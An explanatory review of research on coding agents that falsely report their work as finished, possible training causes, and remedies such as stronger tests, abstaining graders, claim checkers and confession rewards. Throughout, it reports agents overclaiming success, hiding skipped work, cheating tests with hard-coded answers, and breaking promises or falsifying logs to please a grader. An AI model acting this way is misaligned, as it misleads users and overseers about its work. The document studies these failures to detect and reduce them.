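For *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) took a random sample from a collection of real conversations between developers and coding agents. One researcher compared 435 of the agents' reports with the records of the work that preceded them, and another verified the results. Of these reports, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, and 57 contained three or more.

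"Unfaithful" is a broader term than "overclaim". It covers claims that contradict the record or go further than it supports, including some wrong counts and mistaken technical explanations. To see which kinds are common, Yang and colleagues classified a separate set of 339 claims that agents had withdrawn or corrected after a user objected, and found that 69.3% overstated the success of the work. This set excludes any claim that no user noticed.

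In 56 of the 339 cases, the agent treated a limited check as proof of something larger. One agent rebuilt a plugin that had been freezing a program at startup. The new version passed a test in 19 milliseconds, but with a stand-in for the program's real services. The agent told the user that the program should now start normally. The user tried it at once, and it froze again. The agent hadn't fabricated the work or the test result, but the test couldn't show whether the program would start with its real services.

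In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) found fewer contradictions when they asked coding agents to build or improve other agents, such as one that translates scientific papers. Of 61 final reports on building new agents or raising agents' scores, nine claimed a completion that the record contradicted. None of the nine admitted partial failure.

That count leaves out false claims of success based on misleading test scores. Builders could test each new agent on two sample cases. In eleven runs, the finished agent scored at least 90 out of 100 on those samples, but the average score on hidden cases was 9.9. A builder that reported success in one of these runs would have had high sample scores to support the claim.

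### What the laboratories measure

Anthropic tests its models for false claims about their own work and has reported large improvements. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 includes a test in which a model summarises a coding session with failing tests and missing features. According to Digital Applied (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote dishonest summaries 65.2% of the time, compared with 4.6% for Fable 5 and 3.7% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, reported that the model was less likely than its predecessors to claim falsely that it had completed a task. The card also reported that the model was less honest than recent Claude models when a system prompt (the deployer's standing instructions) asked it to assert something false that seemed harmless.

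Fable 5's result was very different on OverclaimBench, where the model claimed a full review in 39 of its 53 incomplete runs (74%). The two evaluations differ in many ways, but one difference may help explain the results. A failing test shows explicitly that the work isn't done, whereas skipping a file produces no error, so the agent has to compare the files it opened with those it was asked to open. A model that honestly reports failing tests may not be as honest about failures that nothing has flagged.

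### How training could produce the habit

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, offers an explanation in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, published in April 2026. In his experience with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, the models often skipped the hard parts of large jobs, claimed to have finished, and almost never said that they were unsure of their work. This happened mostly on difficult tasks and on tasks that a program can't easily check. He thinks the main cause is the way companies grade hard-to-check tasks during training. Spelled out, the argument has four steps:

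1. Graders that can't check whether the work was done score part of a model's training.
2. These graders give credit for signs of completion, such as a confident summary or a long list of finished items.
3. Training therefore makes those signs more common, whether or not the work behind them exists.
4. The habit persists when people use the model.

Suppose a judging model reads only the agent's final report, and passes 80% of reports that claim a finished job and 30% of those that admit a gap. An agent that has done half the job earns an average reward of 0.8 if it claims to have finished and 0.3 if it admits that it hasn't. Doing the other half would also earn 0.8, so the extra work adds no reward over a false claim. If the judge caught and failed a fraction *c* of the false claims, each false claim would earn 0.8(1 − *c*) on average, and admitting the gap would earn more only if *c* were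 above 62.5%.

In this example, a claim of success works like the trigger phrases that models learn to exploit. If the judge caught no false claims, a calibration reward based on its verdicts would favour stating 80% confidence in any work the agent presented as finished, no matter how little of it the agent had done.

#### Graders that can't check the work

The best evidence that such graders have trained real models is OpenAI's explanation, reported by Smyth and colleagues, for why its model o3 made false claims about its own actions. OpenAI attributed the claims to graders that had rewarded attempts that looked successful. This explanation is not a controlled comparison, but OpenAI, unlike outside researchers, could see the graders. Neither Smyth and colleagues nor Greenblatt measured how much of any model's training uses such graders.

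A grader might be unable to check a claim such as "I reviewed all 60 files" because the sentence doesn't show whether the agent opened them. OverclaimBench's judging model could check only because a separate program had gone through the records and given it a list of untouched files.

#### Credit for signs of completion

Several studies suggest that judges reward the appearance of success. Yang and colleagues describe Qwen-AgentWorld, in which a model learned to predict what an agent would see after each action. The model began to insert assurances of success into its predictions, which raised its scores from a judging model without making the predictions more accurate. In another project, an assistant in training started adding notes that called its own answers helpful or perfect, until the developers gave the judge a rule against it. Smyth and colleagues cite research in which training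 on human ratings also made models more convincing to evaluators without a matching gain in correctness.

Greenblatt saw something similar when he used AI reviewers to check other agents' work. The reviewers sometimes accepted write-ups that claimed work an agent hadn't done, even when he had told them to look for that exact kind of cheating. Runs that cheated and exaggerated could look better to a reviewer than runs that had achieved more.

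Judges aren't always fooled, however. Yang and colleagues mention a test in which a model gave the same persuasive answer to every question, with no information about the task, and won less than 1% of comparisons. A bare assurance was evidently not enough, at least for that judge. But an agent that has done most of a job can surround a false claim with true details, which make the claim harder to detect.

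#### Reinforcement of what the grader seems to want

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether reinforcement learning makes a model more responsive to its grader's supposed preferences. They used copies of o3 that OpenAI had saved early and late in a training run that aimed to improve its capabilities and included no safety training.

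The researchers then changed what the copies believed by training them on thousands of invented documents, including news articles, memos and academic papers. For one version of each copy, the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at any cost and company leaders who want honesty. For the other version, the documents described the reverse. Each version was given a coding task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could finish only by using it.

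| Saved copy of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late copy's honesty depended heavily on what it was told about rewards. Its 87% rate of breaking the promise was close to its rate before it saw any of the documents. Telling it that the grader rewards completion changed its behavior little, while telling it that the grader rewards honesty changed it a great deal. We would expect this if the model already behaved as if completion was rewarded, although the documents may also have made honesty more prominent in general.

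The pattern recurred in a second task, in which a model could succeed only by falsifying a log. Højmark and colleagues also ran a version with harmless preferences, such as single or double quotation marks in code. As training went on, the model increasingly followed the grader's supposed preference when it conflicted with that of users or company leaders. Its choices changed much less when users and leaders conflicted with each other. This difference makes it less likely that the late copy was simply better at absorbing documents.

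This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model's honesty depend on what it believes about its grader. But the evidence comes from a single training run, and breaking a promise differs from falsely reporting that work is finished. The experiment also changed what the model believed its grader preferred, not how well the grader could check the work.

#### From training to use

Evidence on whether the habit persists is mixed. OpenAI trained later models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure, and it said this reduced the kind of false claim o3 made. Smyth and colleagues ran OverclaimBench on three GPT-5.6 models released after that change. The models claimed a full review in 48% of their incomplete runs and failed to disclose the gap in another 45%. The training may still have helped, since nobody has run OverclaimBench on a version of GPT-5.6 trained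 without it. But a model can learn to admit that a task is impossible and still not disclose that it skipped part of a task it could have finished.

In *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?*, Ivanov, Rana and Prabhakaran (2026) tested coding agents on business tasks outside programming. They set up a fictional company in Odoo, a program that businesses use to manage sales, stock and staff. Agents running GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote and ran code to do jobs such as filling two furniture orders within a budget. The agents almost always reported success, whether their solutions were good, mediocre or wrong.

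In one job, the rules allowed purchases only from American vendors. Odoo stores each vendor's country, but the agent wrote code that looked for words such as "American" or "Northern" in the vendor's name. The code ran without an error. Odoo would have immediately rejected a command with a misspelled field name, but it had no check against buying from the wrong country. Ivanov and colleagues suggest that training on code, where tests and error messages give constant feedback, had taught the models to assume a task has succeeded if the code runs.

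Their case study covered only 20 scenarios and didn't test that explanation. Unlike Greenblatt's, the explanation doesn't require a bad grader. The graders in training could have been perfectly clear about code, as long as code that ran nearly always did the job. The trouble would begin when the model moved to work where code that runs may not do the job.

Smyth and colleagues describe a similar possibility for an agent's reports. If the training jobs were so easy that the agent always finished them, its claim to have finished was always true, and the grader never had a false claim to penalize. A model that learned to finish and then report completion would look the same as one that learned to report completion regardless, until a job was tedious enough to skip. In Hogarth's terms, the feedback would have been accurate but the learning setting unrepresentative. Better graders would fix the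 problem Greenblatt describes, but fixing this one also requires harder training jobs.

### Other explanations

An agent might also claim success falsely because it can't tell that it has failed. This probably accounts for many cases. Yang and colleagues describe an agent that added code to create missing database tables and reported that the tables would now exist. It hadn't detected that its routine discarded every instruction it was supposed to run. The near-chance AUROCs in Kaddour and colleagues' study also suggest that models often can't distinguish bad patches from good ones.

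Limited ability is a weaker explanation for an agent's false claims about its own actions. Greenblatt found that when he asked Opus 4.5 whether it had completed all its instructions, it typically said immediately that it hadn't. On OverclaimBench, more capable models within the Claude and GPT families were no less likely to mislead when their review was incomplete. An agent may still lose track of what it opened during a long job, but carelessness alone should also make agents sometimes report gaps that don't exist.

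Models may also have learned to make false claims of success by imitating people. They learn to write partly from text such as developers' summaries of changes, which usually list what the developer did and perhaps seldom what they skipped. If imitation were the main cause, false claims should be common before reinforcement learning begins and shouldn't increase much during it. Højmark and colleagues' results suggest otherwise, but they concern promises and logs. None of these studies counted false completion reports at successive stages of training.

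Differences between models are another reason to doubt that imitation alone explains how models report their work. When Grok-4.6 left a review incomplete, it usually said nothing about the gap (54 of 82 runs) and rarely claimed full coverage (8 runs). Claude Opus 5 always either admitted the gap (25 of 61 runs) or claimed full coverage (36 runs). Both models presumably learned from similar human writing, so something later must have shaped how they report. It could be the companies' training or, since the two models ran in different products, the instructions built into each product.

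Pressure to stop early could explain why agents leave work undone. Training may penalise long attempts, or cut them off and fail them when they exceed the context window. Greenblatt noticed that Opus 4.5 often declared a job finished just before it ran out of context. But an agent can stop early and say so. A second experiment by Smyth and colleagues suggests that leaving work undone and failing to report it are partly separate problems. They required six models to split the reviewing among several subagents, or helper agents, and found that this produced more complete reviews than requiring the models to work alone. Yet when reviews were still incomplete, the models claimed full coverage about half the time and failed to disclose the gap 83% to 100% of the time, depending on the model.

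Prompts also matter, as the requests to look for bugs show. An instruction to be thorough, or a built-in template for a cheerful summary, might encourage an agent to overstate its work. Greenblatt tried to solve the problem with prompts and only partly succeeded. Opus 4.5 often ignored an instruction to resist its tendency to stop early. He then set up his software so that the agent couldn't exit until it wrote that it had gone through an entire checklist. This was in effect a small grader that checked only the claim, and the agent sometimes made the claim without having gone through the checklist.

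His observations come from one person's use of two models on unusually hard jobs, and they don't separate difficulty from unclear verification. Tasks that are hard to check are often hard to do, so agents would fail at them more often and have more occasions to claim success falsely, even if every grader in training had been perfect. He gave about a 70% chance that the behaviour would be greatly reduced within a year on tasks like his, but thought it very likely to persist on tasks where even experts disagree about what counts as success.

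### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to have varied how clearly a grader can verify work during training and measured the effect on false claims of success. Smyth and colleagues say that a causal test was beyond the scope of their study. OpenAI's account of o3 comes closest to direct evidence, but it is a diagnosis made after the fact.

Researchers could test whether unclear verification causes false claims by training two copies of a model on the same long review jobs. The judge would read only the final report from one copy, but for the other it would also receive a list of the files the agent had opened. The researchers would then give both copies new jobs and compare how often each made false claims among reviews that were equally incomplete. If the copy judged on reports alone made many more, unclear verification would be a cause. If the two copies did equally badly,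 limited ability or imitation would look more likely.

Training copies only on jobs short enough that they always finish them would test whether false claims of success can arise without a bad grader. These copies would never have made a false claim to a judge during training. If they still falsely claimed full coverage when later given a long job, even a judge with perfect records would not have been enough to prevent the habit.

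## Ways to make the feedback kinder

Training against a test suite already gives an agent frequent and usually prompt feedback. Making that feedback kinder means restoring the other three conditions: valid verdicts, unambiguous verdicts, and training tasks that resemble later use.

### Repairing the tests

Repairing a test suite removes errors that the corrected verdict can only average out, and a developer may not need to repair every suite. Zhang found that 18 of the 250 MBPP training problems accounted for about half of the solutions that passed the original tests but failed the extended ones. A small audit before training can show roughly which problems these are. Zhang sampled 16 solutions to each problem from the untrained model and counted these false passes. The problems with the most false passes were largely those on which the model later earned undeserved reward (a rank correlation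 of 0.80).

Gupta and Joshi describe the figure as the result of a repair that removed half of the errors, but Zhang only calculated it, without repairing anything. Some of the 18 problems also rank high because the extended tests are faulty, so a repair would have to fix both sets of tests. If truly wrong programs cluster on the same problems as the rest, halving the original tests' errors would cut the average overconfidence they cause from about four points to two. The audit also requires a second, larger test suite, which most projects lack.

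People can do the repairs, but they take time. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes a revised benchmark for which 23 engineers spent 404 hours on 200 tasks that automatic audits had flagged, or about two hours per task. Whenever they rewrote an instruction, a second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the reference patch had to solve the task from the new text. The new version went into the benchmark only if that engineer's solution passed the hidden tests.

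This is a good way to find tests that reject correct work, but it misses tests that accept wrong work. The engineers also didn't write new tests, so they dropped 33 of the 34 tasks whose main fault was weak testing. Rajan later had Claude Sonnet 5.5 look for wrong patches that pass the tests on 100 of the 642 remaining tasks, and it found one on 23 of them. One such patch was a query rewriter that consisted of a table of the 16 queries in the tests.

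Language models can write the missing tests far more cheaply, but their tests are often too strict. In *SWEPatchTest*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had coding agents write test suites for 619 tasks and ran them on 82,579 patches that the official tests had labelled correct or incorrect. GPT-5.6-sol's suites rejected 88.6% of the incorrect patches but accepted only 50.2% of the correct ones. Claude Opus 5's suites were more balanced, rejecting 85.9% of the incorrect patches and accepting 66.8% of the correct ones. If a developer scored an agent's confidence against suites like GPT-5.6-sol's, the agent would learn to report about 46% confidence when its work had a 90% chance of being correct.

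The usual safeguard is to run each new test on the reference patch and discard the test if the patch fails. Rajan also requires each test to reject the wrong patch it targets. Both checks require running the code. A judging model that only read the new tests classified 7 of 8 faulty tasks as repaired, but running the code confirmed only one. With both checks in place, Rajan obtained working tests for 290 of 324 wrong fixes in the SWE-smith training data. The earlier repair runs, on 11 tasks, cost about $2 to $6 each in model fees.

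A test can pass both checks and still reject correct work, because the first check uses only one correct patch. Lu and colleagues describe a generated test for the web server Caddy that accepts the reference patch but rejects another correct patch. The test requires an error when a certain setting is empty, a requirement that isn't in the bug report. Running each new test on several independently written solutions would catch more of these mistakes.

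Stronger tests may also produce a better agent. *Arctic-SWE* (2026) reports that strengthening the tests used to train small coding agents improved their results on new tasks, which it did not do in Zhang's experiment with short exercises. The stronger tests also lowered the agents' apparent success on the training tasks. An agent that had learned its confidence from the weaker tests would therefore be overconfident, so a developer who strengthens a suite should expect to repeat the calibration training.

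Answer checkers are easier to repair. Rewritten reference answers like those Xin used reveal faults without manual labeling, and some fixes are as simple as ignoring stray spaces and punctuation.

### A verdict of "cannot tell"

A pass-or-fail grader has to pass or fail an attempt even if the test machine crashes or the task is too vague to judge. A grader with a third verdict, "cannot tell", could leave such attempts out of the confidence score.

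*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) uses a verdict like this to label mathematical proofs. A model writes several independent reviews of each proof, and further reviews check whether the reported flaws are real. If enough of the reviews that gave the lowest grade are confirmed, the proof gets that grade. If no review finds a real flaw, it gets full marks. Otherwise, the researchers discard the proof or send it to an expert.

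*Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) describes a finer scale, from "verified" down to "refuted". A claim counts as refuted if any required check contradicts it, and as partly verified if some checks pass and the others are unavailable. No intermediate claim can get a better verdict than the claims it depends on. If the only evidence for the final result comes from existing records, the grader abstains. Models still interpret the task and choose the checks, so the grader can certify wrong work if a model overlooks a requirement.

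Dropping the unclear cases can bias those that remain. Suppose an agent makes 100 attempts that look equally promising to it, and half are correct. Subtly wrong work is often hard to refute, so the grader can't decide on 30 of the wrong attempts but only 10 of the correct ones. Dropping those 40 leaves 60 attempts, of which 40 are correct, so the success rate appears to be 67% instead of 50%.

| | Correct | Wrong | Share correct |
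|---|---|---|---|
| All attempts | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| Clear verdict | 40 | 20 | 67% |
| Cannot tell | 10 | 30 | 25% |

Only the 60 attempts with a clear verdict affect the confidence score, so the agent scores best by stating 67% confidence in work that has a 50% chance of being correct. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) describes a grader that may decline to decide with two numbers: its coverage (the share of cases it decides) and its error rate on those cases. This grader has 60% coverage and a zero error rate, and neither number shows the bias.

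The feedback is biased if the grader decides on correct and wrong work at different rates. Here it decides on 80% of the correct attempts and 40% of the wrong ones, which doubles the odds of success among the attempts that remain. Work with a 10% chance of being correct would appear to have an 18% chance. The bias can also run in the other direction. If a grader finds counterexamples easily but can seldom confirm that a proof is complete, it will mostly decide on wrong work, and the model will become underconfident.

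A developer can correct the bias by sending a random fifth of the undecided attempts to an expert and counting each result five times. In the example, the expert would review 8 attempts and find about 2 correct and 6 wrong, which would count as 10 and 30. This works only if the expert can decide the cases that the grader couldn't.

The developer also has to choose what reward to give an undecided attempt. An honest attempt never averages less than 0 under the combined reward, so a reward of 0 for undecided attempts gives the model no reason to write work that nobody can check. Removing undecided attempts from their group is riskier, because training would then make weak attempts less likely if they get a verdict but not if they are too obscure to judge.

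Judging models may not abstain when they should. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* reviews research finding that large models given too little information tend to answer wrongly instead of abstaining. One can test a judge by withholding the evidence and counting how often it still decides. This test is imperfect because a model can sometimes answer correctly from memory.

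### A stronger grader for confidence

A developer could grade a model's answers with fast tests and its confidence with a slower check, such as a much larger test suite or an expert review. Ma and colleagues already train the two with separate signals, although both signals come from one grader. If the slower check covers a random sample of attempts, and the model can't tell which ones are in it, the model has the same incentive to be honest as if every attempt were checked. The sample can also include real requests that have no tests, which makes the training more representative of later use.

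Scoring confidence with a stronger grader helps make an agent honest about its work, but it doesn't improve the work. Suppose an agent knows a trick that makes a wrong patch certain to pass the fast tests. It would earn the full reward for the answer, and it would also earn a perfect confidence score by stating a 0% chance that the patch is correct. To discourage the trick, the stronger grader must also affect the reward for the answer.

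Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how to do that with a limited number of checks in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*. In one of their two settings, models solving programming problems had learned to supply their own test function, which the grader ran. About a quarter of attempts cheated when the experiment began. The researchers ran the real tests on at most a third of the passing attempts, starting with groups in which few attempts had passed, because rare passes have the most influence on training. In a group of 16, a single pass gets a value of +3.75 if the other attempts fail, while eight passes get +0.97 each.

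Cheating fell almost to zero within about ten steps. When Li and colleagues instead chose groups at random, with the same penalty and the same limit on checks, 36% to 52% of attempts were still cheating at the end. The size of the penalty also mattered. A pass earned 3.5, an ordinary failure 0.5, and a caught cheat −2.5. If a caught cheat had earned 0.5, all rewards would have been equal in any group where every pass was a cheat, and the model would have learned nothing from that group.

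The method assumes that the stronger grader is reliable and can detect the trick. Reliable checks may also have to be very frequent. In a version of the planted-trigger experiments described by Gupta and Joshi, an exact checker replaced the faulty one on some training steps. Preventing collapse required an exact check on every second step, and even then the model kept producing the trigger.

Targeted checks are good for stopping cheating but bad for measuring confidence, because the groups with few passes are not typical. Measurement needs a random sample that includes failed attempts, since some of those are correct. The sample can be fairly small. Suppose an agent states 80% for every patch, but only 70% are correct. If its confidence were accurate, the number of correct patches among *n* checks would average 0.8*n*, with a standard deviation of √(0.16*n*). A developer who raises the alarm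 only when the count is at least 1.645 standard deviations below that average will accuse a well-calibrated agent about one time in 20. To catch the overconfident agent four times in five, the developer needs

$$n = \left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2} + 0.84\sqrt{0.7 \times 0.3}}{0.1}\right)^2 \approx 109$$

That means checking about 110 patches and raising an alarm if 81 or fewer are correct. The number of patches to check depends on the stated confidence and, much more, on the size of the gap.

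| Stated confidence | True success rate | Checks needed |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50% | about 150 |
| 80% | 70% | about 110 |
| 95% | 85% | about 45 |
| 80% | 75% | about 420 |

The engineers on SWE-Bench Pro V2 needed roughly two hours per flagged task. At that rate, 110 checks would take 220 hours. A company training a large model can manage that, but those checks cover only one level of confidence. An average over all levels can hide errors that cancel out, such as confidence that is too high for weak work and too low for strong work. Checking five levels separately may take around 500 checks.

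The patches should also come from different tasks. If a developer used eight attempts at each task, and correctness had a correlation of 0.5 between attempts at the same task, the developer would need 4.5 times as many checks to get the same precision.

More checks don't help if the trusted reviewers are wrong. Suppose they reject 10% of correct work and accept no wrong work. A perfectly calibrated agent that states 80% would then appear to succeed 72% of the time, and a larger sample would only strengthen the false conclusion that the agent is overconfident. This is a real concern, given how inconsistent the maintainers in METR's study were.

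### Checking reports against the record

An agent's final report usually contains several claims, and one verdict on the whole task doesn't show which are true. Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector to check each claim separately. It gives GPT-6 Astra the full report and the preceding record of commands and outputs. The model picks out the claims that the record can confirm or refute, labels each one faithful or unfaithful, and quotes its evidence. Its instructions list the kinds of error the researchers had found in earlier reports, such as attributing a test result to the wrong version of the code.

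The researchers compared FaithDetector's output with human labels for 2,356 claims in 409 real reports. FaithDetector caught 87.0% of the unfaithful claims, and 90.9% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. When they simply asked the same model to find unfaithful claims, it caught 59.7%, and 78.8% of its flags were correct. In one report, an agent had promised a list with "infinite scroll" but built one with a "Load more" button. FaithDetector flagged this mismatch, which the simpler prompt missed.

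As a training grader, FaithDetector would therefore accept 13% of unfaithful claims and reject about 2% of faithful ones. False rejections add up in long reports. An accurate report with 20 claims would have a 36% chance of at least one false alarm if the errors were independent. In one false alarm, an agent said that an installation command had created a file. The command normally does so, but FaithDetector flagged the claim because the agent hadn't looked for the file afterwards. A developer who penalised every flagged report would teach agents to write shorter, vaguer ones.

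Checking claims one by one also misses what a report leaves out. If a model cheats to make the tests pass, a report that says "all tests pass" is still literally true. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) gave models coding tasks that they could not complete honestly. Three of the models cheated in 264 of 360 attempts and clearly explained the conflict to the user in only 72 of those.

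Yang and colleagues recommend that reports also state what remains unverified. If the agent must always fill in that part, leaving out a known gap becomes a false claim the grader can check. They also suggest testing a report grader on an overstated, an accurate and an overly cautious description of the same work. The accurate one should score best, or the grader will reward an agent for withdrawing true claims along with false ones.

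FaithDetector's accuracy was measured on reports by agents that had not been trained against it. Yang and colleagues warn that training against an imperfect detector may teach agents to evade it, but they haven't tested this. Repeating the human labelling on a fresh sample during training would show whether the 13% was growing.

### Rewarding honest self-criticism

Asking a model to look for bugs in its work can lower its confidence, but a prompt doesn't create a lasting incentive to report them. Shao and colleagues built that incentive into the reward used to train DeepSeekMath-V2. The model writes a proof, critiques it, and grades the proof 1 (complete), 0.5 (minor errors) or 0 (fatally flawed). Before this training, the model tended to call its proofs correct even when a separate verifier easily found flaws.

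That verifier, a language model trained on experts' grades, grades the proof. A second check then asks whether the flaws in the model's critique exist and justify its self-grade. The proof's grade has a weight of 0.76 in the reward. The self-assessment has a weight of 0.24 and depends on both the accuracy of the self-grade and the quality of the critique. With a sound critique, the rewards are:

| Verifier's grade | Self-grade | Reward |
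|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

Admitting failure earns more reward than a false claim of success, but much less than a correct proof, so the model gains nothing by writing a bad proof on purpose. The second check stops it from inventing flaws to go with a low grade. The verifier also needed this check, because in training it could earn full reward by giving the right grade while citing flaws that didn't exist. Adding the check raised the average quality score of the verifier's reviews from 0.85 to 0.96 without changing the accuracy of its grades.

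Because the reward depends on the absolute difference between the two grades, it trains the model to give its best guess rather than a probability. A proof with a 60% chance of being complete gets the same grade of 1 as a proof with a 95% chance.

Experts confirmed that DeepSeekMath-V2 solved 5 of the 6 problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, and on problems it didn't fully solve, it usually identified the real gaps in its proofs. When Shao and colleagues used the model's self-grades to choose among many proofs, the chosen proofs scored well above average, though the team's own verifier assigned those scores.

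If the verifier misses a gap in a proof, honesty lowers the model's reward. A model that sees the gap and gives its proof a 0 earns 0.76, while one that doesn't mention the gap earns 1. The second check doesn't help, since it examines only the flaws that a critique reports. More reviews help if the verifier sometimes detects the gap. If each review had an independent 20% chance of finding it, eight reviews would all miss it 17% of the time, and 64 reviews almost never. But if the step is beyond the verifier's ability, 64 reviews are no better than one.

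*AdvancedMathBench* (2026) trains a newer verifier with a similar check on its reasoning and accepts a proof only if it passes all eight reviews. This reduces false acceptances but increases false rejections. If each review independently rejected 5% of correct proofs, only about 66% of correct proofs would pass all eight. *LeanPRM* (2026) takes its training labels partly from outside the language model. It labels a proof correct only if a Lean version compiles and a reviewing model confirms that the written steps match it. Lean's kernel rejects invalid steps, but the reviewing model can still overlook a mismatch, and the method works only for proofs that can be translated into Lean.

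OpenAI's "confessions" (2025) apply the idea to misbehaviour more generally. As *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes them, the model writes a separate confession after its main answer, and the reward for honesty is independent of the reward for the task. If an agent that passed its tests by cheating would lose the task reward by confessing, it would do better to stay silent. With separate rewards, it keeps the task reward either way and gets more by telling the truth. A developer can therefore learn about the cheating from the confession, but the agent still has an incentive to cheat.

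Using such admissions to penalise cheating can also penalise honest work. In *hacktrace* (2026), a penalty based on a self-report score fell increasingly on honest attempts. Those that passed scored 0.30 on average, later rising to 0.37, compared with about 0.01 from a detector trained on behaviour. The model also solved fewer new problems honestly under the self-report penalty (16.8% against 21.5%), though that difference could be due to chance.

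Someone or something still has to judge whether a confession is true. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives the example of a football referee whose every decision is checked after the match by an infallible video review. A referee who earns a reward for each correct call does best by calling what they believe they saw. If the video had a blind spot, the referee would do best by calling whatever the video was going to show.

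An imperfect judge can still give a model an incentive to admit cheating. Suppose the judge rejects a fraction *c* of false denials and a fraction *e* of true admissions, and the model gets a reward of 1 for each report the judge accepts. The average reward is then 1 − *e* for admitting a cheat and 1 − *c* for denying it. Admitting is better rewarded whenever *c* is larger than *e*, so even a judge that catches 20% of false denials is useful if it rarely rejects a true admission. For cheats that leave no trace in the record, *c* may be close to zero, and then the incentive disappears.

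Training models to be honest in simple cases could also make them more honest in harder ones. *Split Personality Training* cites work in which models trained to admit factual mistakes on easy questions, where the truth was known, also became more willing to admit hidden objectives. Its own method trains an honest reporter in an adapter, a small set of extra weights that stays off while the model does its main work. Training the adapter therefore can't change how the model does that work, whereas training for confessions adjusts the same weights that do the task and could make the model worse at it.
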